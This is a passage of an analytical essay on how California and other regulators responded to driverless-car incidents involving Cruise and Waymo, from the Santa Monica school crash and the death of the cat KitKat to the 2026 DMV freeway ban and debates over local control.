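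A suspension also applies to only one company. As KQED reported on the day, the order against Cruise didn't affect Waymo, which kept its permit and its right to charge fares. That is fair if the fault lies in one company's software, but it leaves the general rules unchanged. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sought a wider change. In his office's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), he welcomed the DMV's decision and again urged the CPUC to reverse the August expansion. Waymo's approval survived, and the city's supporters turned to the legislature with SB 915, a 2024 bill on local control.

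Arizona's suspension was more improvised. The state hadn't required Uber to apply for permission to test, so it had no permit with written conditions to suspend and later restore. The governor's letter stopped the tests but included no public list of what a company had to prove.

### Santa Monica, January 2026

At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica. She had got out of a car waiting in a line of traffic and run across the street between that car and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was doing 17 mph. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph stretch had ended about 40 feet earlier, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A Waymo employee in Michigan called emergency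 services and later directed the car to the side of the road.

Waymo contacted NHTSA the same day and within a week published an account of the crash, *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026). The company reported that its car had detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and had braked to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to its computer model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, which is a large difference for a child.

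The imagined driver in the model is sober and always watching the road, which is a higher standard than real drivers meet. But the model gives that driver the same speed and position as the Waymo car when the danger appears, so it tests how quickly the car reacted but not whether it should have been going more slowly.

A rough calculation shows how much the starting speed could matter. With steady braking, a car loses a fixed amount of speed squared over a given distance:

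$$v_{\text{start}}^2 - v_{\text{impact}}^2 = 17^2 - 6^2 = 253$$

The square root of 253 is about 16, so if the car had started to brake at the same spot with the same force, but from less than about 16 mph, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. It might therefore have missed her if it had kept to the 15 mph limit it had just left. The calculation is crude, because it takes the speeds from Waymo's account and ignores where the girl would have been a moment later. The same method also gives a result that favours Waymo, since a person driving at the legal 25 mph who braked as little as the driver in Waymo's model would have hit her at about 23 mph.

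On 28 January, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation into whether the car had shown "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children and a crossing guard nearby. Waymo's comparison does not address that question. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency would look at how the software is meant to behave around schools and what the car did after the impact. The investigation covered an estimated 3,067 cars running the same generation of Waymo's system.

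The NTSB opened a separate investigation. Its preliminary findings in March did not determine the cause, but they corrected one detail. The first accounts said the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. Video showed the SUV waiting in a line of cars at a stop sign, a situation that a careful driver could more easily anticipate outside a school in the morning.

#### Local reactions

Santa Monica's street-safety campaigners didn't demand a ban. In Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash* (2026), Leonora Camner of Santa Monica Families for Safe Streets said that speeding and distracted human drivers were the main danger to children. She thought that more Waymo cars, along with better street design, would make the city safer. A group like hers could have been a powerful opponent of Waymo. The city announced no policy change.

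The Teamsters took the other side. In a statement reproduced in KABC's *CA Teamsters call for suspension of Waymo's operating license after child hit* (2026), two of the union's California leaders asked the CPUC to suspend Waymo's permit indefinitely. They cited the girl's injury and Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses even after a recall, and wrote that robotaxis "threaten workers' jobs and are now terrorizing our kids". The union was organised and made a clear request to a body with the power to grant it, but it lacked evidence that the car had done anything a good driver wouldn't have.

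In neighbouring Los Angeles, Councilmember Ysabel Jurado introduced a motion on 3 February that mentioned both the girl and the school buses. It asked city staff to report on the federal investigations, their possible effect on the city's authority, and the city's financial liability from lawsuits over driverless cars. The Los Angeles City Council (2026) adopted its transportation committee's report on the matter on 22 April by 12 votes to none, with three members absent. Requesting a report is about the most a California city can do under state law, and voting for one carries no political risk.

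State permits were unaffected.

| | Tempe, 2018 | San Francisco, 2023 | Santa Monica, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Death | Critical injuries | Minor injuries |
| What the car did wrong | Failed to brake for a person it had detected | Drove on with a person underneath | Possibly too fast for the conditions |
| What officials learned at first | The police released a video | Cruise left out the dragging | Waymo reported the crash the same day |
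| State action against the company | Suspension after 8 days | Suspension after 22 days | None |
| Change to general rules | None requiring an application to test by late 2019 | None in the suspension itself | None from the city |

Three cases are too few to separate these influences, because they differ in almost every way. Both suspensions followed severe injuries, so a regulator may need serious harm before it will stop a whole service. If Waymo had hidden the Santa Monica crash for ten days, it might well have faced a harsher response, even though the injury was much milder than in the other two cases. It is harder to say what would have happened if the girl had died and Waymo had reported everything at once.

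### Deaths and injuries that led to little regulation

Some much worse crashes have had less effect on the rules than the cases above. In the two fatal crashes of 2025, one in San Francisco and one in Tempe, another driver's vehicle ran into a Waymo. The California DMV still approved a larger territory for the company that November.

On 26 July 2026 a driver hit a woman pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles, then crossed into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo. The woman was in critical condition and two passengers in the Waymo reported injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. ABC7 San Francisco named Waymo in its headline, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), although the Waymo had not touched the woman. CPUC staff approved Waymo's expansion plan the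 following month.

Another car also struck the man first in a death in Dallas in August 2026, where only the state could have imposed a restriction.

The San Francisco crash of 2023 also began when a human driver hit a pedestrian. Cruise's leaders were right about this and spent the night trying to get it into the news. If the Cruise car had stayed where it first stopped, the crash would have been much more like the one on Venice Boulevard. But the car then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet, and the DMV based its order on that and on Cruise's failure to mention it.

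## The death of a cat and the demand for local control

On 27 October 2025, two years after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, a Waymo car ran over and killed a shop cat called KitKat in the city's Mission District. The collision injured no people, and Waymo's injury rate does not count animal deaths. Eight days later a member of the Board of Supervisors, the legislature of San Francisco's combined city and county, stood outside the shop and called on the state to let counties vote on whether robotaxis may use their streets.

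### What happened on 16th Street

KitKat, a tabby, had lived for six years at Randa's Market, a liquor store whose owner, Mike Zeidan, had taken him in to catch mice. KitKat wandered between the nearby bars, and neighbours called him the Mayor of 16th Street. At about 11:40 pm a Waymo was waiting outside to pick up passengers, and as it pulled away, a rear tyre ran over the back half of KitKat's body. He crawled to the pavement, where people from the bars tried to help, and died soon afterwards at an emergency vet's.

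Waymo confirmed the collision three days later in a statement to Mission Local (2025), a neighbourhood news site, saying that a cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away". The company offered sympathy and promised to donate to a local animal organisation. Two witnesses told the site the next morning that KitKat had sat in front of the car for about seven seconds before walking under it.

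Zeidan had footage from the shop's security cameras but kept it private until early December, when he decided people should see what had happened. According to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025), a passer-by named Meg Brigman saw the cat go under the car and crouched beside it to coax him out, but he moved towards the back. Brigman stepped away, and the car drove off within seconds. KitKat had been under the car for about 25 seconds, by Mission Local's count.

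Waymo's first statement was therefore misleading about the timing. A spokeswoman said the company had left Brigman out to avoid suggesting that she was to blame. That may be true, but leaving her out also hid the detail that reflected worst on the car, which had pulled away as soon as she stepped back from trying to rescue the cat underneath it. Cruise had lost its permits partly for leaving facts out of its account to regulators. Waymo's omission was in a statement to the press, and the company lost some trust but kept its permission to operate. On 21 November, two weeks before the video came out, the DMV approved a much larger territory for Waymo.

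Brigman, who describes herself as a big supporter of Waymo, thinks a human driver would have stopped to ask her what was wrong. Missy Cummings, the George Mason University engineer, told Mission Local that robotaxis lack "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight. She added that the cars "don't have a memory", which is too sweeping, since driving software commonly tracks things that pass behind other vehicles. But Waymo confirmed that its cars have no sensors underneath, and this one drove off over a cat it had almost certainly detected in front of it.

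A human driver at midnight could easily have missed the cat too, but a woman crouching by the front wheel would have been harder to miss. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies vehicle technology, told the Times that Waymo's cars are good at predicting how passers-by will move and can follow a police officer's hand signals. It is much harder for software to work out why somebody is peering under the car. Brigman also had nobody to talk to, and the only official way for a person outside a Waymo to report a problem was to scan a QR code that led to a page of contact details.

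### The rally and the resolution

Within days, neighbours had left candles, flowers, tins of cat food and a carved pumpkin around a tree outside the shop. On 4 November nearly 70 people gathered there with Jackie Fielder, the supervisor for the Mission, and officials of the Teamsters union. Fielder complained that politicians had decided the future of driverless cars "behind closed doors in Sacramento", the state capital. Tony Delorio, who leads a local Teamsters branch, wanted technology companies to follow "our rules, starting with local control". Chris Arvin, of a citizens' council that advises the city's transport agency, spoke for bus passengers who get stuck behind Waymos.

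A remark by Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had helped the speakers make their case. Mission Local noted that on the day KitKat died, she told an audience that a driverless car would inevitably kill a person one day and that society would accept it.

Fielder introduced her resolution the same afternoon. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Legislation Introduced at Roll Call* (2025) describes it as a request that the legislature and the governor let residents vote on whether to allow driverless cars in their county. Three of the other ten supervisors co-sponsored it. The clerk also listed KitKat under "In Memoriam", below two people.

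The resolution could not bind anyone, because San Francisco has no permitting authority over robotaxi services, as SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, acknowledges on its website. It also moved slowly. It went to a committee that Fielder chaired, and neither of the other two members had sponsored it. On 20 November the committee heard another resolution introduced on the same day as hers but did not take hers up, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Government Audit and Oversight Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025). It is unclear whether the full board ever voted on it.

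### The bill that came before the cat

Fielder was reviving an older proposal. Dave Cortese, a Democratic state senator from the San Jose area, had introduced SB 915 on 9 January 2024, eleven weeks after the DMV suspended Cruise. Under the bill, a company with approval from both the DMV and the CPUC would still have had to wait until the city or county passed an ordinance authorising its service. The ordinance could have capped fares and the number of cars, and required data, annual inspections and access for disabled passengers. Local officials could also have charged fees to cover the cost of enforcing it, according to 48 Hills, a San Francisco news site.

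San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 11 to 0 in February 2024 to endorse the bill. Its resolution, *Supporting California State Senate Bill No. 915 (Cortese)* (2024), cites the Cruise crash and also driverless cars that had blocked emergency vehicles and delayed medical care. Mayor London Breed let it take effect without signing it. Oakland, Los Angeles and the counties of Los Angeles and San Mateo passed similar resolutions, according to the Teamsters (2024). The San Mateo Daily Journal reported that San Mateo County's vote was unanimous and came while the state was close to approving Waymo's service there.

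State legislators, who would have had to give up the power, were less enthusiastic. The bill passed the Senate but met opposition in two committees of the Assembly, the lower house. According to KQED, the transportation committee tried to "gut and amend" it, that is, to replace most of its contents but keep its number. Cortese withdrew the bill in June 2024.

A narrower bill, AB 1777 by San Francisco Assembly member Phil Ting, passed that year. It created the notice that police have been able to send to driverless car companies since July 2026. Until then officers had nobody to ticket, so when police in San Bruno, just south of the city, stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had to let it go. The notice carries no automatic fine, but it puts the violation on record with the DMV, which controls the company's permit. AB 1777 also requires a voice link in each car so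 that emergency officials can speak to a remote employee.

AB 1777 probably passed because it closed a gap that few people wanted to defend and took no authority away from the state. It would have done little for KitKat, because pulling out over a hidden cat is not obviously a traffic violation and the law's voice link is for emergency officials, not bystanders like Brigman.

### Arguments for and against local control

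Cortese's main argument for local control was accountability. City councils and county boards pass ordinances in any given week, and their members answer to the people who use the streets. State agencies can also leave problems for cities out of their reviews, as CPUC staff did when they ruled San Diego's worries about blocked trolleys out of scope.

San Francisco had a similar experience with Uber and Lyft, which the state also regulates. The county's transportation authority estimated in 2018 that ride-hailing companies accounted for nearly half of the increase in the city's traffic congestion between 2010 and 2016. Some campaigners also don't trust the state to be neutral. Governor Gavin Newsom has vetoed several bills on autonomous vehicles that the Teamsters supported, and one of the utilities commissioners who voted on Cruise and Waymo in August 2023 had been a senior lawyer at Cruise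 until 2021.

Opponents of local control mostly object to a patchwork of rules. In Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight*, self-driving car consultant Brad Templeton said that separate rules for every county could make the service impractical. Even Cummings, one of the industry's best-known critics, called a system of county bans a "bureaucratic nightmare", and none of the experts Mission Local contacted supported Fielder's plan. Even a short trip can cross a county line. San Francisco's airport is in San Mateo County, so a ban in either county would end robotaxi rides between the city and its airport.

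Fielder answered that California has hundreds of cities but only dozens of counties. County control would limit the number of rulebooks to 58, but it would also make the decision less local. Los Angeles County has nearly ten million people in 88 cities. A countywide vote could force robotaxis on a city that didn't want them, or keep them out of one that did.

A more serious objection to local control comes from the crash statistics. If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, a county that bans them puts some of their passengers back into more dangerous cars. Voters who have heard about a cat's death and several traffic jams could choose this without realizing it. A state agency could make the same mistake, but it has to read the safety case before it decides.

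A vote might also have disappointed the people at the rally. In GrowSF's July 2025 poll, 67% of San Francisco voters wanted the city to allow driverless cars. KitKat's death may have lowered that figure for a while, but a county referendum would probably have kept Waymo in the city. Margarita Lara, who lives around the corner from the shop, told KQED she would "absolutely not" vote to allow robotaxis in the neighbourhood, but she might have been outvoted. People can reasonably want a say in a decision they expect to go against them, but it was easy to confuse the demand for a say with the demand to get rid of the cars.

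Cummings suggested a compromise in which counties could ask the state to keep driverless cars out of particular places, such as an area with many homeless encampments. The DMV can already restrict where a company operates, so the main changes would be to give counties a formal way to ask and to require the DMV to answer. This would give local officials influence over the places they know best and leave the service running everywhere else.

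Cortese himself turned to statewide standards. His 2026 bill, SB 1246, would impose fines of up to $10,000, payable to the local government, for each car that obstructs an emergency operation, according to a resolution before the Los Angeles City Council (2026). It would also set requirements for staffing and responses to problems, with a $5,000 fine for each violation and possible suspension of a company's permit after three. Companies would have to publish monthly figures on stoppages and obstructions.

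In July 2026 nine San Francisco supervisors, including Fielder, sat as the county's transportation authority and voted to support SB 1246 and seek amendments to it, according to SFCTA's *Resolution No. 27-01* (2026). The demand for a local vote had persisted in San Diego, where the transit agency's directors voted 12–1 in January 2026 to ask the state for that right, Times of San Diego (2026) reported.

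### Why this cat

The Times estimated that human drivers kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco. They killed at least twelve other cats there in the weeks before KitKat died. Mission Local estimated that drivers nationwide probably hit more than a million animals a year. Both estimates are rough, but nobody disputes that human drivers do nearly all the harm.

In May 2023, before KitKat, a Waymo killed a small dog in San Francisco while driving itself with a safety driver on board. Waymo said the dog had run out from behind a parked vehicle. The dog's death made the news but led to nothing like the campaign of 2025.

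The focusing-event checklist helps explain the difference. Both deaths were sudden, and both were unusual because a computer was driving. But hundreds of people had met KitKat, photographs of him already existed, and there was a place where strangers could leave flowers. Probably few people outside the dog's household knew it. By 2025 there was also an organised group with a proposal, the Teamsters, who had been campaigning for local control for nearly two years. When the dog died in May 2023, SB 915 did not exist and Waymo could not yet charge for driverless rides in the city. The deaths of the twelve other cats were not unusual in this way, and no organised group had a use for them.

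The case falls short on the last item, a venue with power. The supervisors had the attention but no authority. The DMV could restrict a fleet, but the death of one cat would have been weak grounds for doing so. Only the legislature could grant a county vote, and it had adjourned in September and would not return until January.

The attention had some lasting effect on news coverage. On 30 November another Waymo hit and killed a small unleashed dog. Such news now had an audience that it had lacked when the earlier dog died in 2023. The Times observed that people angered by KitKat's death were watching for robotaxi mishaps, and a new round of stories followed.

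### Exploitation or a fair warning

In *Fielder Exploits Tragedy for Politics, and Possibly Profits* (2025), GrowSF, the advocacy group behind the polls, accused Fielder of using a tragedy for political ends. There is plenty of evidence that the demand for local control came before KitKat's death. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Resolution supporting California State Assembly Bill No. 33, Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), passed in July, had already backed a bill to require a human on board some autonomous vehicles. Five weeks before KitKat died, Rubio-Cornejo, the head of Los Angeles's transport department, recommended in *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that her city support bills for local control. Even Action Network's *Let the People Decide*, an undated letter campaign for the county vote, covers recalls, traffic jams, blocked emergency vehicles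 and money for public transport without mentioning KitKat.

Local control was also a poor remedy, since a county vote would not add sensors under the cars. Zeidan saw this more clearly than most of the speakers at the rally. He told KQED that if he had to vote, it would be for more sensors underneath, and that a child could have been in the cat's place. Human drivers had killed at least a dozen pedestrians in San Francisco that year, which was a far larger safety problem.

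But Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs normally attach existing proposals to new events, and doing so doesn't show whether a proposal is good. The blind spot is real, whatever the Teamsters' interest in drivers' jobs. No Waymo has sensors underneath, so the evidence for a fleet-wide weakness doesn't depend on one incident. It is uncertain how often that weakness matters.

A rough calculation suggests that waiting Waymos rarely kill animals. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area at the end of 2025. Assuming each made 20 pickups a day, which is not a company figure, they would make about 7.3 million pickups a year. KitKat's is the best-known case of an animal dying under a waiting Waymo. Even if ten more deaths had gone unnoticed, the rate would be about 1.5 per million pickups. Nobody knows the rate for human drivers, so we can't tell which is better, but this rate is far too low to justify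 closing a city to robotaxis.

The cat's death may justify a change to the cars, because the next thing underneath could be a person. The Cruise crash had already shown how dangerous that is. Scott Moura, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, linked the two incidents to the lack of sensors under the cars. Industry experts told Mission Local that sensors there would quickly get too dirty to work. Even without them, software could hold a car still when something has gone under it and not come out, and a microphone and speaker would let a bystander tell a remote employee to stop the car. Holding the car would sometimes delay passengers unnecessarily, since the cameras could miss an animal leaving on the far side.

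The protest was a fair warning about what the cars can't sense, though a question to the DMV would have served it better than a referendum. The DMV could have asked every company what its cars do when a person or animal disappears beneath them, and whether a bystander can stop one. KitKat's death is weak evidence for local control, because a local government would have had no better idea than the state how to prevent it. San Francisco's stronger argument was its supervisors' 2024 complaint about blocked emergency vehicles, since that is a problem for the city and crash rates leave it out.

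## Blocked streets and construction zones: how repeated failures led to a freeway ban

Just over a year after a Waymo killed KitKat, the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state because of incidents in which the cars hit no one. During that year, Waymo's cars had stalled in a power cut, passed stopped school buses, driven into closed freeway lanes and jammed the streets around a fireworks show. For most of the year, officials held hearings, wrote letters and accepted Waymo's repairs, but the DMV imposed the ban after one of those repairs failed.

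### The December power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers must, but the cars sometimes send the company's remote staff a request to confirm that they may go. Waymo explained afterwards that so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. The cars waited, some at junctions, and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

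Driverless cars that ask for confirmation at a failed traffic light do little harm when one light is out, but they cause problems when hundreds fail together, so millions of miles of ordinary driving could not have revealed the weakness.

City officials could do little except ask questions. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called on Waymo to report what had stranded its cars, and in March 2026 the company appeared at a public hearing of the Board of Supervisors. First responders said at the hearing that the cars can seriously endanger emergency services by blocking streets, KQED reported. Sam Gebler, president of the firefighters' union, said that when the first Waymo in a line gets stuck, the rest "turn into paperweights".

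### School buses in Austin

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing. By late November 2025, Austin's school district had counted 19 times since the start of the school year that a Waymo had driven past one. Five of them came after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the school day until it had fixed the problem. Waymo kept its service running. In December it recalled the software in about 3,000 cars, but its cars continued to pass stopped buses after the recall.

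This fault was easy to describe to a regulator because the traffic rule is plain, cameras on the buses had recorded the violations, and Waymo's first correction had failed. But the school district had no authority over robotaxis, and Texas's new state authorisation for driverless services was not yet in force, so the state had no permit to restrict. The case went instead to two federal agencies, NHTSA and the NTSB, which both opened investigations.

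### The DMV's new rules

California's DMV had begun making its existing permit system more flexible before any of these incidents. Its *Notice of Proposed Action*, from April 2025, proposed "incremental enforcement measures" for incidents that did not call for a full suspension. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department took comments on its drafts in three rounds, the last in January and February 2026, a few weeks after the power cut. It announced the final rules on 28 April.

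KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* presented the rules as a response to years of illegal and unsafe manoeuvres that the police could do little about. That explanation fits the new police notices, which the legislature ordered in 2024. The power to partially restrict a permit seems more like a response to the Cruise case, because in 2023 the DMV had no formal measure between asking for a smaller fleet and suspending the permits.

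The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* contains the text of the rules for deployed cars. Several of them bear on incidents without injuries:

- Partial restriction: the DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard".
- Recalls: the DMV can immediately suspend cars that are subject to an open federal recall of their driving software, but only those cars.
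- Requests for information: the DMV can ask a company to identify every incident of a given type and supply video and software versions. A credible report from another agency, a member of the public or a website is enough to start an inquiry.

- Urgent police notices: an officer who sees dangerous driving can mark a notice for priority review, which cuts the company's deadline for passing it to the DMV from 72 hours to 24.

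The rules also allow the DMV to ask how often the cars have handled the same situation safely, but don't require it to.

The companies also got some of what they wanted. The DMV stopped collecting reports of every disengagement, meaning each time a test car's software switched off or its driver took over. It agreed with the industry that these reports mixed dangerous failures with routine precautions. An earlier draft of the rules had also required an indicator, readable by emergency crews outside the car, that showed when the car would remain stopped. The final rules require only a light inside the cabin to show that the automation is on. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, objected to this concession. To find out whether a stalled Waymo is about to move, a firefighter has to ask a remote employee, whom the company must make available within 30 seconds.

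The Teamsters thought the rules were too permissive. In August 2026 the union's California branch sued to overturn the part that allows companies to test heavy driverless trucks. Its co-chair Peter Finn argued that the dangers Waymo's cars pose would be far greater in trucks up to 16 times as heavy (Teamsters, 2026). The suit challenges how the DMV made the rules, so Waymo's incidents help the case more politically than legally.

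### Closed lanes and a recall

In a freeway construction zone, crews use cones, signs and parked trucks to close lanes that may have been open a few hours earlier, and people work on foot where cars normally travel at 65 mph. A driver who misses the cones may have only seconds to correct the mistake.

On 18 May 2026, less than three weeks after the DMV announced its rules, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones. MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the company halted freeway trips that month in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that in June it recalled the software in 3,871 cars because of similar incidents in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May. Potter adds that Waymo's recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones.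 The cars were to stay off freeways until they had new software. Waymo sent them back in late July, saying it had updated the software and made other improvements.

Waymo called its withdrawal from freeways voluntary, while the DMV later referred to "prior restrictions and corrective actions" without saying who had imposed them. The DMV let the cars continue on city streets, although its new rules allowed it to suspend every recalled car. Suspending them all would have been excessive for a fault that affected freeways, and it might have discouraged other companies from reporting defects, since they usually decide for themselves when to file a recall.

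A recall gives only limited assurance that a problem has been fixed. The company writes the new software and decides when it is ready, and NHTSA does not have to test it before the cars return to the road. If the repair doesn't work, regulators may not find out until another incident occurs.

### The Fourth of July

Waymo was still off the freeways when its cars caused another jam in San Francisco. More than 30 of them got stuck in the only parking area for the Fourth of July fireworks and blocked it for hours. Others stopped in traffic lanes as the crowds left, and the city's shuttle buses could not get through.

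Mayor Daniel Lurie had promoted San Francisco as the birthplace of the driverless car, so his complaint carried more weight than a longstanding critic's would have. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote to the state's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin. Lurie wanted companies to prove, before deploying their cars, that they could handle large crowds and changing traffic during major events. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported other big events, including football's World Cup and basketball's All-Star Weekend.

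Lurie's proposal would be hard to turn into a test. Failed traffic lights stopped the cars in December, and crowds and heavy traffic stopped them in July. A company could rehearse for both and still fail in an earthquake. It would be easier to limit how long a stalled car may block a street, whatever the cause, and to require enough staff to clear a whole fleet.

On 4 July, the new power to order robotaxis out of an area had been in effect for three days. After an official asks to use it, a company has up to 30 business days to supply the necessary information. The power is meant for emergencies, and a crowded fireworks show may not count as one.

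### The CPUC approves a larger territory

On 14 August 2026, six weeks after the fireworks, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) let Waymo expand its paid service. The new territory included San Diego and Sacramento, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026).

The request went through a simplified procedure, which lets the commission's staff approve an application themselves when they "need only determine as a technical matter" whether it fits what the commission or the law has already authorised. Anyone may protest, but only on six grounds, which include faulty notice, a conflict with the law and material errors in the company's data. Protesters may not reopen policies the commission has settled.

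Huneycutt cited no crash statistics in the approval. He left road safety to the DMV, which had approved the territory a month before the power cut and six months before the construction-zone incidents in May. The DMV's approval remains valid until the agency suspends or revokes it or Waymo gives it up. So the law didn't require either agency to reconsider the year's incidents before Waymo's territory grew.

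CPUC staff happened to open a final ten-day period for objections on 18 May, the day Waymo's cars entered the construction zones. Nobody objected, and staff would probably have rejected an objection about construction zones as out of scope.

The approval did take much longer than earlier ones:

| Waymo's request | Filed | Approved by staff | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
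| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

CBS News had reported that Waymo planned to carry its first San Diego passengers in mid-2026. Part of the delay came from the staff's request in May for more detail on disruptions and on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars. Another 78 days passed between the end of the objection period and the approval, and Huneycutt gave no reason for that wait. The incidents may have made staff more careful, but the larger territory and the new vehicle could also have added to their work.

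Waymo answered the question about disruptions by describing its incident response teams and how it communicates with stranded riders. Its updated plan also lets support staff arrange a replacement ride when a trip is interrupted. These measures help riders, but a Passenger Safety Plan isn't meant to help buses stuck behind Waymo's cars. San Diego's transit agency had raised that problem, and the city began its own crackdown on Waymo in September.

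### The freeway ban

On 5 November three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break. Officers run a traffic break by driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the traffic behind them, usually to protect people or clear something from the road ahead. Video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

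The DMV restricted Waymo's permits for public service and driverless testing on 11 November, six days after the cars entered the closure, and announced the decision on 17 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". He cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where people were working, despite the corrections that followed the incidents in May.

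The new rules use the phrase "imminent hazard" for restrictions imposed without notice. Two provisions allow such a restriction, and the DMV has not said publicly which one it used. As with Cruise's suspension, requesting a hearing would not have paused the restriction.

The DMV has a lot of discretion in making such a finding. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, points out that the rules don't define even their more common test, "unreasonable risk". Waymo could therefore have lost the use of the freeways even if it had proved that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do.

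Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That may be fair for the traffic break, since the DMV mentioned only one, but it describes the closures poorly. The three cars in November don't count as three independent failures, because a missing cone or a badly placed sign could have misled them all, and human drivers too. But Waymo had reported more than a dozen earlier entries, in two metropolitan areas, and had then changed its software to prevent them.

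### Why the DMV acted in November

Waymo had the same kind of failure in May, under the same rules, and the DMV accepted its corrections. In November the DMV banned the company from freeways, although nobody reported an injury on Route 101. The main difference was that the earlier corrections had failed. Waymo's explanation and software update after the first incidents had given the DMV some reason to expect safe driving, but another update could not provide the same reassurance.

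Two other differences may have contributed. In May, Waymo voluntarily took its cars off the freeways, so the DMV had less need to order it. In November, a video of a Waymo trying to get around the police was widely shared. The DMV mentioned both November incidents in its statement, but based its finding of imminent hazard on the construction zones.

| Incidents | What regulators had asked for or Waymo had tried | Who could restrict the service | Result |
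|---|---|---|---|
| KitKat's death, October 2025 | No earlier correction | DMV | Proposed resolution on local control |
| School buses in Austin, from autumn 2025 | Software updates, which failed | No state agency yet | Recall and federal investigations |
| Power cut, December 2025 | No earlier correction | DMV | City hearing and questions to Waymo |
| Closed freeway lanes, spring 2026 | No earlier correction | DMV in California | Temporary withdrawal and recall |
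| Fourth of July, 2026 | Plans for major disruptions | DMV | Mayor's letter to the state |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | Recall and software update, which failed | DMV in California | Freeway ban |

Austin's school bus case shows that a repeated fault isn't enough to bring restrictions unless an agency can act on it. San Francisco's jams show that it may not be enough even when an agency has that power. The December and July jams looked alike to bus riders but had different triggers, so the DMV could not point to one defect that had persisted after a repair. Blocking a bus is also harder to call an imminent hazard than driving among road workers, although blocking a fire engine could be just as dangerous.

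The people at risk may also have mattered. Omishakin's agency includes the DMV, the highway patrol, and Caltrans, which runs the state's freeways. The incidents at the closures and the traffic break endangered road workers and police officers, whose employers could raise the problem within the state government without a rally or a bill. People who had mourned KitKat had to persuade the legislature to give their county a new power, while the DMV already had the power it needed in November and a specific defect to use it against.

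This also explains why the ban didn't require a surge of public anger. Three cars in a closed lane, whether empty or occupied, are less likely to upset people than the death of a cat, and the announcement came six days after the order. The video may have added some pressure, but the DMV already had a record of the earlier incidents and a promise that the cars had improved.

### What Waymo has to prove

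The restriction remains until Waymo submits evidence that convinces the DMV the cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their approved conditions. The DMV must then lift it. Waymo can gather some of that evidence on freeways, where it is still testing with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The DMV has not published how much evidence would be enough. The method that gives an upper bound on fatal crashes also works here. If the cars pass *n* different closures in a row without entering one, the 95% upper bound on their chance of entering the next is approximately

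$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the cars handled 300 closures without a failure, that would show that the chance of failure is probably below 1%, and 3,000 would show that it is probably below 0.1%. If the fleet met a hypothetical 500 closures a week, even a 0.1% failure rate would send a car into a closed lane about once every two weeks. Test cars that met ten suitable closures a night would need 300 nights to reach 3,000.

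Test mileage is a poor measure of how much experience a driverless car has with road closures. Under the 2026 rules, a company that wants to add a new road type must test its cars for at least 25,000 miles. At 60 mph that takes about 417 hours, during which the cars might meet very few closures. Simulation can cover many more closures, but it has to reproduce the odd layouts that confused the cars. The DMV could ask Waymo to test the new software on recordings of every known incident, and then on closures that its engineers had not used to design the fix.

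A narrower restriction might have been possible. The rules would have let the DMV limit the hours of freeway service or require a person in each car, and Waymo could have avoided closures that Caltrans had announced in advance. But those announcements would not cover a sudden police operation or an emergency repair. A ban on all driverless freeway trips is easier to enforce and doesn't depend on the cars recognising the situations they have been getting wrong.

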